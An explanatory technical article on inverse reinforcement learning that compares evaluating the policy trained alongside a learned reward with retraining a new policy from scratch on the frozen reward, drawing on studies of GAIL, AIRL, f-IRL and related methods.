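# Retraining policies from scratch on learned rewards versus evaluating the policy trained alongside them

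## What does it mean to retrain a policy on a learned reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods are machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from examples of an expert performing a task. Most of them also train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, while learning the reward. A researcher can then judge the reward in two ways. The quicker way is to measure how well that policy performs the task. The slower way is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from a random start. In practice, the two tests often give different results.

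### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error inside an environment. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out the usual formalism, and a self-driving car makes it concrete. At each step the car is in a state s: its position, its speed, the traffic around it. It takes an action a, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A reward function r(s, a) assigns the step a number. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run:

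J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now contributes 8.1.

The return depends on both the policy and the reward function. A car that speeds and tailgates gets a high return if the reward is for speed alone, but a low one if the reward also penalises closeness to the car in front. Much of what follows depends on which reward function was used to compute a given score.

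### Learning the reward from an expert

Nobody has written down the right reward function for driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could state how much weight each factor should get. People who teach a young adult to drive demonstrate rather than state these weights.

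Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, framed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An alternative is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at any intersection the expert never visited. An IRL method might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference to streets that appear in no demonstration.

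Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The worst case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. It is therefore consistent with any demonstration, but a new policy trained on it would learn nothing. IRL methods therefore add a criterion for choosing among the candidates. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes one popular choice, the maximum-entropy assumption that the expert takes a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along it. A trajectory worth one unit more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely. Under a zero reward, all trajectories are equally likely, so it poorly explains a driver who takes the same road every morning.

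In simulated studies, the experimenter defines the task with a reward, called the true reward, and hides it from the learning method. The method produces a learned reward from the demonstrations. A policy's true return is its expected total under the true reward, and its learned return is its expected total under the learned one. Outside simulation there is usually no true reward, so researchers use substitutes such as how often a robot completes the task.

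### Rewards that differ and still agree on the best policy

One kind of ambiguity deserves its own definition. Take a reward r and any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms sum to −Φ(s₀) over any run, because each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This sum depends only on the start state, so it changes the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, and whichever policy had the highest return before still has it.

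Over a run of T steps, the added terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but runs that stop need an extra rule.

Suppose the car's destination is 3 km away, Φ is the negative of the remaining distance in kilometres, and γ = 1. Shaping then adds 1 for each kilometre nearer and subtracts 1 for each kilometre further away. A direct route totals +3. A route that first heads 1 km the wrong way gets −1 and then +4, which also totals +3. The car gains nothing by wandering, but it gets feedback throughout the trip, whereas a reward only for arriving would give none until the end. A car that runs out of time 1 km short totals only +2. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applies the extra rule here, a correction at the last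 step that makes the shaping terms sum to exactly zero for every run.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the invariance and a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other added reward for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment.

Shaping does change how hard the reward is to optimise. The extreme case is a potential equal to the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would collect from each state onwards. Sapora and colleagues point out that, in an environment without randomness, an agent with this shaping needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. The computation needed for planning can grow exponentially with how far ahead an agent must look, so this shaping can reduce it greatly. But the effect of shaping is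 also a problem for training on a learned reward, because a learning algorithm may find the optimal policy quickly on one reward and hardly at all on another that has exactly the same optimal policy.

### The training loop

IRL methods differ in their mathematics, but most of them run some version of this loop:

1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
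2. The method updates the reward so that the expert's trajectories score higher than the policy's.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its return under the new reward.
4. The cycle repeats until the reward can no longer separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's, or until the budget runs out.

In the driving example, an untrained car swerves, so the reward update lowers the reward for swerving. The policy update then removes the swerving. The car may now tailgate, which the expert never does, so the next reward update lowers the reward for tailgating, and so on.

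Sapora and colleagues write the loop as a game between a policy π and a reward f, with π_E for the expert:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Reward training widens the gap between the expert's return and the learner's, and policy training closes it. Adding a shaping term to the reward f shifts both returns by the same constant, which cancels in the subtraction. The objective therefore has the same value for a reward that is easy to train on and a shaped variant that is very hard to train on.

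Many recent methods use a discriminator as f. This classifier is trained to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward. Training a policy and a discriminator in alternation is called adversarial imitation, and its best-known forms are GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). In step 3, classical IRL trains the policy to an optimum for the current reward before updating the reward again, while GAIL and AIRL improve the policy only slightly in each round, which saves a great deal of interaction with the environment.

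Abbeel and Ng's method is an early version of the classical kind. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Each round picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. The loop stops when the margin falls below a small number ε. At that point, at least one of the policies found is guaranteed to have a true return within ε of the expert's. The guarantee covers only the policies. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants a car that drives well on the same roads.

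### Why anyone would want the reward

The classic reason comes from Ng and Russell, who call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They say the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on that presupposition, in a passage that Sapora and colleagues quote.

Route planning shows the advantage of a succinct reward. Sapora and colleagues count the parameters that a learner needs for a road network. With, say, 1,000 junctions and 3 roads out of each, a cloned policy for one destination needs 3,000 entries, one for each choice at each junction. Each new destination needs its own policy, so covering all 1,000 takes 3 million entries. A reward that scores each road needs 3,000 entries in total, and a planner can use it to reach any destination.

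A change of body is a harder case for the policy. Gammelli and colleagues note that the best way for one robot to do a job may be a poor one for a robot with different limbs or strength. Copying the actions then makes little sense, but a reward that describes the job could still be used to train the new robot. This kind of reuse, where the dynamics, body, start states or goals change before retraining, is usually called transfer.

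A reusable reward can be valuable even when the task stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a researcher who later gets a more powerful training algorithm, or wants a different network architecture, and would like to train again on the existing reward. That would save collecting the human data again.

Researchers can also inspect a learned reward function, which may show what an expert cares about more directly than a list of actions does. Ng and Russell proposed IRL partly to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

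All of these uses except inspection discard the policy trained alongside the reward and train a new one. McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who doesn't plan to retrain can discard the reward and keep the policy.

### The two tests

In-loop evaluation scores the policy that the loop has already produced, the in-loop policy:

1. Run the IRL loop to the end.
2. Take the final policy, with no further training.
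3. Let it act in the environment many times and average its true return.

Retraining scores a policy that had no part in the loop, the retrained policy:

1. Run the IRL loop to the end and freeze the final reward.
2. Set the in-loop policy aside and create a new one with random parameters.
3. Train the new policy on the frozen reward until it converges, which in practice means until its learned return stops rising.
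4. Let it act in the environment many times and average its true return.

The last step uses the true reward because errors in the learned reward do not show up in the learned return. A policy that has found an odd behaviour the learned reward overvalues will have a high learned return.

McKinney and colleagues study rewards learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour rather than from demonstrations. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler and the retrained policy the relearner. In their simulated-robot experiments, both use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a difference in algorithm cannot explain a gap between them. They train five relearners on each learned reward, a sensible precaution because every run starts from random parameters. In their small grid-like environments, they compute a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, without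 trial-and-error training.

Here are some invented scores for a case in which the tests disagree:

| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Expert | 100 |
| In-loop policy | 95 |
| Retrained policy | 30 |

Judged by in-loop evaluation alone, the method would be a success because it recovered 95% of the expert's performance. Retraining reveals a retraining failure, meaning that the retrained policy scores far below the in-loop policy on the true reward. McKinney and colleagues go further and deny that a method with such a result has learned a reward at all, which is contestable. The two results don't contradict each other. Both policies faced the same roads and the same final reward function, but the in-loop policy had trained on every version of the reward the loop produced, while the retrained policy had trained only on the last one.

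## How can a good policy come out of a reward that cannot train another?

A policy trained alongside a learned reward can be excellent even when the final reward is nearly flat, or wrong about most of what an untrained policy does.

### The loop as a game

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats learning from an expert as a two-player zero-sum game. The payoff is the expert's return minus the learner's under the reward f, J(π_E, f) − J(π, f). The reward player is a rule that updates the reward to increase this payoff, and the policy player is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy to reduce it.

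A solution is a saddle point, a pair (π\*, f\*) at which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose the policy player is able to copy the expert exactly and the reward player is able to choose a reward of zero everywhere. Copying the expert holds the payoff to 0 whatever the reward, and the zero reward holds it to 0 whatever the policy, so the payoff at the saddle point must be 0. No policy can push it lower against f\*, which means that

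J(π_E, f\*) ≥ J(π, f\*) for every policy π

No policy gets a higher return than the expert under the reward f\*, but other policies may do equally well. A perfect copy of the expert paired with the zero reward is a saddle point. A training loop can therefore solve the game exactly and output a perfect policy, yet end with a reward that cannot train a new one because every policy gets the same return under it.

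Many methods change this by adding an entropy bonus. The entropy H(π) measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and the policy player now maximises J(π, f) + αH(π), where α sets the size of the bonus. For a single decision, the best reply is

π(a) ∝ exp(f(a)/α)

Each reward has exactly one such policy. Under the zero reward, that policy picks every action equally often, so the zero reward no longer fits the expert's behavior unless the expert does the same.

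Ho and Ermon (2016) proved a general version in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced GAIL. If the reward player can choose any function of state and action, and the loop finds the exact solution, then reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus on the resulting reward yields a policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. The proof needs the entropy term to be strictly concave so that the policy player's problem has only one maximum. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which restates GAIL's derivation, also states that the entropy term makes the optimal policy unique.

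So in theory, an exactly solved game with an entropy bonus produces a reward that can train a new policy. But the differences in reward between actions may be very small. Ho and Ermon set α to zero on all their tasks except Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, where they also tried 0.001. At α = 0.001, the formula above makes one action 98 times as likely as another when its reward is only 0.0046 higher (0.001 × ln 98). A new policy can learn that preference from the reward only if the network's errors are smaller than this difference.

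### Solving for the policy or taking a small step

GAIL also doesn't solve the game exactly. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by which player moves cautiously. The cautious player follows a no-regret strategy, one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In practice, this player takes small steps or bases its choices on the whole history of play. The other player gives a best response each time.

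- In a **dual** method the reward changes cautiously, and the policy player solves the full reinforcement-learning problem for each new reward. Classical IRL mostly works this way.
- In a **primal** method the policy changes cautiously. GAIL and AIRL belong here, although in practice they take small steps on both sides. Each round of GAIL makes one gradient step on the discriminator and one step with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once.

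Suppose that round 40 of a dual method solves the problem for reward f₄₀, and the resulting policy matches the expert. Training a new policy to the optimum on f₄₀ means solving the same problem again. With an entropy bonus, the problem has only one solution, so the new policy will match the expert too. Round 40 therefore already serves as the retraining test, provided that the researcher kept f₄₀ and the training algorithm really finds the optimum.

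A primal method offers no such assurance. Its policy in round 40 comes from 40 small steps on 40 different rewards, and it may be far from optimal for any of them. Sapora and colleagues therefore prefer dual methods for retraining. They attribute the advantage to best-iterate convergence, a guarantee about the best single round rather than an average over rounds.

The assurance requires many interactions with the environment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, solving the inner problem takes on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions, for |A| actions and T steps. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about a million. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed only about as many interactions as it took to train the expert once on the true reward, whereas a dual method needs roughly that many in every round.

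### Why averages don't vouch for the last reward

Proofs about these games often concern averages over rounds, and an average can be right even when no single round is right. For example, suppose an expert drives to work by the river road on half of all days and by the motorway on the other half. The reward is w for the river road and −w for the motorway, so the expert's return is 0 whatever w is. After each round, the reward update subtracts the policy's share of motorway days from its share of river-road days, and lowers w by a tenth of the result.

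Suppose w starts at 0.05, there is no entropy bonus, and the policy is solved fully each time. The optimal policy takes the river road every day, so the update lowers w by 0.1, to −0.05. The optimal policy now takes the motorway every day, so the next update returns w to 0.05, and the cycle repeats forever. On average the policy takes each road half the time, exactly like the expert, and the average reward is 0. But a new policy trained on any one reward in the sequence would take the same road every day.

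Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online essay, warns of such endless loops when a classifier trains only against its opponent's current strategy. It recommends multiplicative weights, the update that Syed and Schapire use, which rescales each feature's weight every round and so retains the effect of earlier rounds. An entropy bonus also helps. With α = 0.1, the best reply to w = 0.05 takes the river road on 73% of days instead of every day, so the correction is smaller. After two updates, w is almost zero and the policy takes each road half the time. Retraining on the last reward then produces the correct policy, provided that the new policy gets the same bonus.

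The general theorems promise less than that about the last reward:

- The dual procedure that Swamy and colleagues analysed in 2021 ends by training a policy, with an entropy bonus, on the average of all the rewards. The guarantee is therefore a retraining guarantee in the literal sense, but for the averaged reward.
- Their primal procedure returns the best policy found in any round. The reward from that round is the one that most favours the expert over that particular policy, and the proof is silent on what any other policy would learn from it.
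- Syed and Schapire's algorithm returns a mixture, which picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it. The guarantee covers the mixture and at least one policy in it, which could come from any round.

The labels "primal" and "dual" don't always predict whether a learned reward can train a new policy. Syed and Schapire's algorithm computes a near-optimal policy for every new reward, which makes it dual by the definition above, yet Swamy and colleagues listed it as primal in 2023. Their own idealised primal algorithm also solves a full reinforcement-learning problem each round, on the average of the rewards so far. A better guide to retraining is whether the loop ever trained a policy to the optimum on the reward someone plans to keep.

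### What the discriminator converges to

In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator. Let D(x) be the probability it gives that a state-action pair x came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability.) Let p_E(x) and p_π(x) be how often the expert and the current policy visit x. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct labels, to which the pair x contributes

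p_E(x) log D(x) + p_π(x) log(1 − D(x))

The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), which rearranges to

D\*(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_π(x))

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, the discriminator's best output there is 3/4. If they visit it equally often, the best output is 1/2. If neither visits it, both terms vanish and every value of D(x) is equally good, so the output is whatever the network's parameters happen to produce.

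Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because, at the optimum, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Strictly, the formula fixes the output at 0.5 only for states and actions that the expert and the learner visit.

A discriminator can guide a policy until it matches the expert and then give the same reward everywhere, because its reward is a slope. Ho and Ermon show that GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's visits and the policy's, a measure of distance that is zero when the two match. With the best discriminator, slightly increasing p_π(x) changes that divergence at a rate of log(1 − D\*(x)). GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is therefore the downhill slope of the divergence at the current policy.

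The discriminator's reward gives a direction for improving the current policy by a small step. It doesn't identify the best policy, and the discriminator has to be updated after each step. Ho and Ermon accordingly describe the discriminator as a "local cost function". *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) points out that convergence proofs for adversarial methods hold only for small policy updates. Retraining from scratch is far outside those conditions, because the new policy starts elsewhere and is optimized fully against one fixed reward. That reward also comes from the point where training converged, where it no longer gives a direction for improvement.

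*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) calls the reward left over from adversarial imitation non-stationary. According to the paper, this reward cannot train a new policy after convergence, and users discard it. The paper reserves the term "stationary reward" for a single fixed function that leads a policy trained on it from scratch to match the expert.

A flat reward can still produce some apparent skill. At D = 1/2, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.69 at every step. If an episode ends when a simulated robot falls over, a new policy can collect more reward by staying upright, although the reward contains nothing about how the expert walks. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, reports this bias when the policy and reward are trained together. On tasks where episodes could end early, this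 always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a standard correction for early endings. A middling score after retraining may therefore be partly due to episode length.

### One choice among three actions

A single decision shows the effect in numbers. On a clear stretch of road, a car can keep its lane, brake or swerve. The expert does these with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), the form AIRL uses, which for the best discriminator equals log(p_E/p_π). The rewards then depend on the learner's current probabilities:

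| Learner (keep lane, brake, swerve) | Keep lane | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 2.28 | −2.30 | −4.38 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.019, 0.001 | 0 | −0.64 | 2.30 |

The first learner starts out swerving most of the time, and the reward heavily penalises swerving. As the learner improves, the penalties shrink. Once the learner matches the expert, the rewards for all three actions are 0, and a new policy trained on them learns nothing. The new policy would choose each action a third of the time if trained with an entropy bonus, and otherwise might end up with any mix of actions.

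Suppose that the discriminator makes a small error at this point and gives swerving a reward of 0.05. If the reward is then frozen, a new policy that maximises it swerves every time, because the discriminator no longer updates to correct the error. The in-loop policy is safe from the same error. If it begins to swerve a little more, the extra swerves appear in the next batch of data, and the next discriminator update removes the error.

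The result in the last row occurs even without network error. This learner is within one percentage point of the expert on every action, and most researchers would call it a success. But it swerves only a tenth as often as the expert, so the discriminator correctly rewards swerving. This reward helps the in-loop policy by raising its swerve rate from 0.1% towards 1%, and it fades as the gap closes. A new policy trained on the frozen reward always swerves, or swerves about 87% of the time with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

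The reward from the first row would have done far better. A policy trained on it would always keep its lane, which is close to what the expert does. In this example, the loop replaced a usable reward with a useless one as the policy improved.

### How AIRL takes the policy out of the reward

AIRL tries to avoid this outcome by building the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator. The network outputs a score f(s, a), and a fixed formula turns it into a probability:

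D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The training algorithm knows π(a | s) because π is its own policy, so it has to learn only f. From the formula, 1 − D = π/(exp f + π). Dividing one by the other gives D/(1 − D) = exp f/π, and the reward becomes

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so training on this reward is the same as training on f with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

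At the optimum the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2, as before. But D can equal 1/2 only if exp f = π, and π now equals π_E, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

In the driving example, f is −0.02 for keeping the lane and −4.61 for each of the other two actions. These values still differ even though the discriminator's output is now the same for every action. A new policy trained on f with the same entropy bonus would choose actions in proportion to exp f, recovering the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

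Anyone retraining on an AIRL reward therefore has to freeze f alone. Freezing the whole expression f − log π, which still contains the old policy, brings back the row of zeros. This distinction may also explain an apparent inconsistency in *f-IRL*. Ni and colleagues include AIRL among the adversarial methods whose reward is useless after convergence, but their table of methods lists AIRL, and not GAIL, as recovering a reward. Arenz and Neumann also treat AIRL as a special case, showing that it fits a non-adversarial formulation with stronger convergence guarantees.

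Fu and colleagues prove that log π_E is also the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. Because log π_E restates the expert's action probabilities, it is debatable whether it should be called the expert's reward. For retraining in the same environment, though, the weak point is the assumption that f has reached its optimum everywhere. The training data don't determine f in states that neither the expert nor the current policy visits, just as they don't determine GAIL's D there.

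### How the reward forgets

Earlier versions of the policy did visit many of those states, and earlier versions of the reward scored them sensibly, but later versions of the reward can lose that information. In an appendix to the AIRL paper, Fu and colleagues write that the rewards learned by IRL methods often fit only the current policy's behaviour, because a reward can "forget" what previous policies learned from it. They say that rewards from the end of training overfit to samples from the current iteration, which makes them difficult to optimise from scratch.

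This happens because all of a neural network's outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update made for one kind of behaviour can shift the scores of others. Training directly corrects only the scores of examples in the current batch. Early in training, the car swerves constantly, the batches are full of swerving, and the network learns to score it low. Then the car stops swerving and starts tailgating. The batches now contain tailgating from the learner and normal following distances from the expert. As the network learns to separate these, its score for swerving drifts, and few examples of swerving remain to correct it.

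Even behaviour that the learner still occasionally shows can be missing from an update. If the expert and the learner each swerve 1% of the time, and each update uses 100 actions from each of them, about 13% of updates contain no swerve (0.99²⁰⁰). No update includes a car in a ditch beside the road, because neither of them ends up there any more.

Forgetting and flatness are different problems. Flatness appears even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited data, because the best output is 1/2 wherever the expert and learner coincide. Forgetting comes from training on limited, recent data and can make the reward steep in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues reduce forgetting somewhat by mixing in samples from the previous 20 iterations.

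The reward's forgetting hardly affects the in-loop policy, which no longer visits the states whose scores have drifted. A new policy starts in those states. It steers and brakes at random on its first trips, and the frozen reward may score them almost arbitrarily. If the scores don't consistently favour any behaviour, the policy doesn't improve. It may also learn a bad behaviour that happens to score highly, and keep it because the reward is no longer updated.

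Sapora and colleagues add that the in-loop policy may converge before it has explored all the relevant states. The discriminator can then overfit to the narrow set of states this policy visits, which may differ from those a fresh policy passes through. Quick progress inside the loop is therefore not necessarily a good sign for the reward, since a policy that improves quickly gives the discriminator fewer examples of early mistakes.

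## Do adversarial rewards fail when retrained in the same environment?

In the two main studies on simulated robots, from 2020 and 2024, new policies trained on rewards from standard adversarial methods did badly, though the researchers tested only a few such rewards. A modified adversarial method in the 2024 study produced rewards that could train a new policy, and so did standard methods in a 2026 shipping study. The robot studies are the cleaner test because the new policy had the same body, physics and task as the old one.

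### Four robots and one demonstration

Ni and colleagues used four standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (four legs). The true reward is mostly for moving forward fast. They trained an expert with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. They then gave each IRL method between 1 and 16 of the expert's runs. For the retraining test, they froze the rewards learned from a single expert run and trained a SAC agent from scratch on each until it converged.

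"f-IRL: Inverse Reinforcement Learning via State Marginal Matching" compares f-IRL, a non-adversarial method, with MaxEnt IRL, the classical maximum-entropy method, and two adversarial methods, AIRL and f-MAX-RKL. The latter is closely related to GAIL. The scores below are true returns as fractions of the expert's, all from one demonstration, and the f-IRL rows average three variants.

| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
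|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MaxEnt IRL | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL | In-loop | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Retrained | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| f-MAX-RKL | In-loop | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| f-MAX-RKL | Retrained | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

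MaxEnt IRL and f-IRL pass on all four robots. Their retrained policies score about as well as the in-loop ones, and sometimes better.

Each round of the training loop continued from the previous round's policy, trained it for 10 more episodes, and then took one small step on the reward. No policy in the loop started from scratch on the final reward, so the retrained scores are evidence that these rewards can train a policy from scratch. If the loop had solved the full reinforcement-learning problem for every reward, it would already have done the retraining test, and passing it again would be expected.

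The improvement on Ant may only reflect that retraining avoided one bad run. MaxEnt IRL's in-loop return averaged 3,179 over just three runs, with a standard deviation of 2,721. Two runs at about 4,750 and one near zero would produce those figures, and 4,750 is 0.80 of the expert's return, almost exactly the retrained score.

### Why the AIRL result says little

AIRL's score on HalfCheetah fell from 0.19 in the loop to −0.03 after retraining. In raw points, it fell from 2,367 to roughly −370, while the expert scored about 12,300. The in-loop policy had already failed before retraining, so this result isn't evidence that competent in-loop policies come with useless rewards.

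The near-zero scores may also be due to the implementation. The original AIRL used TRPO for its policy updates, and Ni and colleagues rewrote it to use SAC so that all methods would share one algorithm. They tuned the learning rates and replay buffer size separately for each robot, but could get it to work only on HalfCheetah. They note that two earlier papers had similar trouble with AIRL. However, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AIRL with SAC imitates the expert well in the original environment, which suggests that the combination can work.

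f-MAX-RKL would have made a better test. It reached 0.94 of the expert's return on Hopper, so there was a good in-loop policy whose reward could have been frozen and retrained. Ni and colleagues left it out, and GAIL too, because they classify both as methods that learn only a policy. Their grounds were theoretical: a discriminator goes flat once the policy matches the expert. The paper's claim that adversarial rewards cannot train a new policy therefore has almost no retraining data behind it.

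Ni and colleagues examined the final rewards derived from two discriminator methods, GAIL and f-MAX-RKL, in a toy problem where a point moves around a square room and should visit every part equally often. For comparison, the rewards from f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL rose with distance from the starting corner, which makes sense because the policy needs more incentive to reach distant places. The GAIL and f-MAX-RKL rewards had a different pattern, which Ni and colleagues say does not lead to even coverage of the room. This supports their view, but the toy problem has only two coordinates and is much simpler than controlling a walking robot.

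### A GAIL-based reward, retrained

Sapora and colleagues ran the missing experiment in 2024. Their baseline was a GAIL-style method with some later improvements, including a gradient penalty, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between similar inputs. The discriminator's input was states only, without actions. They updated the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used 100 expert runs instead of one, so a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the results.

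New policies trained on the baseline's final reward did badly on all four robots:

- On Ant, the true return was negative.
- On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid (a simulated human body), the policies improved for a while and then levelled off below the expert.

Sapora and colleagues suggest that these policies may stay stuck however much more experience they get. But not all adversarial training fails this way. When the researchers modified the GAIL-style loop, new policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better than those trained on the baseline's rewards, given enough training time. With an added shaping term, the new policies scored thousands of points higher than the baseline on Ant. All of these methods used the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations contained enough information to learn a much better reward.

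In an ablation that switched parts of the method on and off, the baseline's reward with a single learner had a correlation of −0.02 (standard error 0.09) with the true reward over the states that the learner visited at the end of the loop. With five learners, the correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.67 for the improved method. A larger reward network made the baseline slightly worse, which suggests that the network wasn't simply too small to represent the task.

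The retraining curves are stronger evidence than a low correlation, which doesn't prove that a reward will fail. Potential-based shaping can change a reward drastically without changing the best policy. The correlation is also measured on states the policy visits late in training, when the discriminator has the least left to distinguish, so we can infer little from it about the states a new policy visits early in training.

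Sapora and colleagues report five runs per method but don't make clear whether each run used a separately learned reward or all five shared one. If they shared one, the five bad results could all come from a single unlucky training loop. The paper also plots the in-loop scores without giving the numbers, and its discussion compares the retrained policies with the expert. It shows that the learned rewards trained new policies poorly, but it doesn't quantify how much worse the retrained policy was than the in-loop one.

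### A frozen GAIL reward that worked

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) applied IRL to ship routes in the Arctic and got a very different result. It froze each learned reward, trained new PPO agents on it from scratch, and counted how often they reached destinations held out from the original training. For GAIL, the reward was the standard −log(1 − D).

| Policy | Held-out destinations reached |
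|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 8.9% |
| Retrained on AIRL's reward | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| Retrained on PEMIRL's reward | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| Retrained on GAIL's reward | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| PEMIRL's in-loop policy | 4.2% ± 1.5 |

PEMIRL extends AIRL by also inferring a hidden context, such as the goal behind a particular demonstration. The policy trained alongside its reward did worse than moving at random, but a new policy trained on that reward reached the destination more than half the time. Evaluating only the first policy would therefore have missed that the reward was usable.

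The GAIL result contradicts the blanket claim that a discriminator's reward cannot train a new policy, but not the theory behind that claim, which concerns policies that match the expert. PEMIRL's policy almost never reaches the goal, so it is far from matching the expert. PEMIRL's reward may have remained usable because adversarial training never got far enough to degrade it. The same explanation would apply to GAIL if its policy also stayed far from the expert.

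The destinations in this study were new, so it does not strictly test retraining in the same environment. New destinations should make the task harder, which makes the success more notable. But reaching a destination is less demanding than matching an expert's return. The agents trained on the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards took less direct routes, and roughly 40% of episodes still failed.

The other version of PEMIRL in the same study, the original implementation, shows the opposite pattern. It gave the recorded routes the highest likelihood, and the routes it generated reached the goal most often, 53% of the time. But new policies trained on its frozen reward succeeded only 35% of the time, with a spread of 24 percentage points between runs. Ranking the methods by how well they reproduced routes would have favoured one of the least dependable rewards.

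### High scores without a retraining test

Strong results in newer IRL papers often don't show whether the learned reward can train a new policy from scratch. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) present their main scores under the heading of reward recovery and policy imitation. Their algorithm, PIRO, is non-adversarial and limits how far the reward can move in each update. Averaged over five runs, it scored 5,967 on Ant, compared with 5,926 for the expert, and 12,587 on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,266.

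These scores appear to come from the policy trained alongside the reward. The paper doesn't describe training a new policy on the frozen reward in an unchanged MuJoCo environment. Its most similar experiments are a 7-by-7 grid, where the learned reward closely resembles the true one, and a test that reuses the learned reward under changed dynamics.

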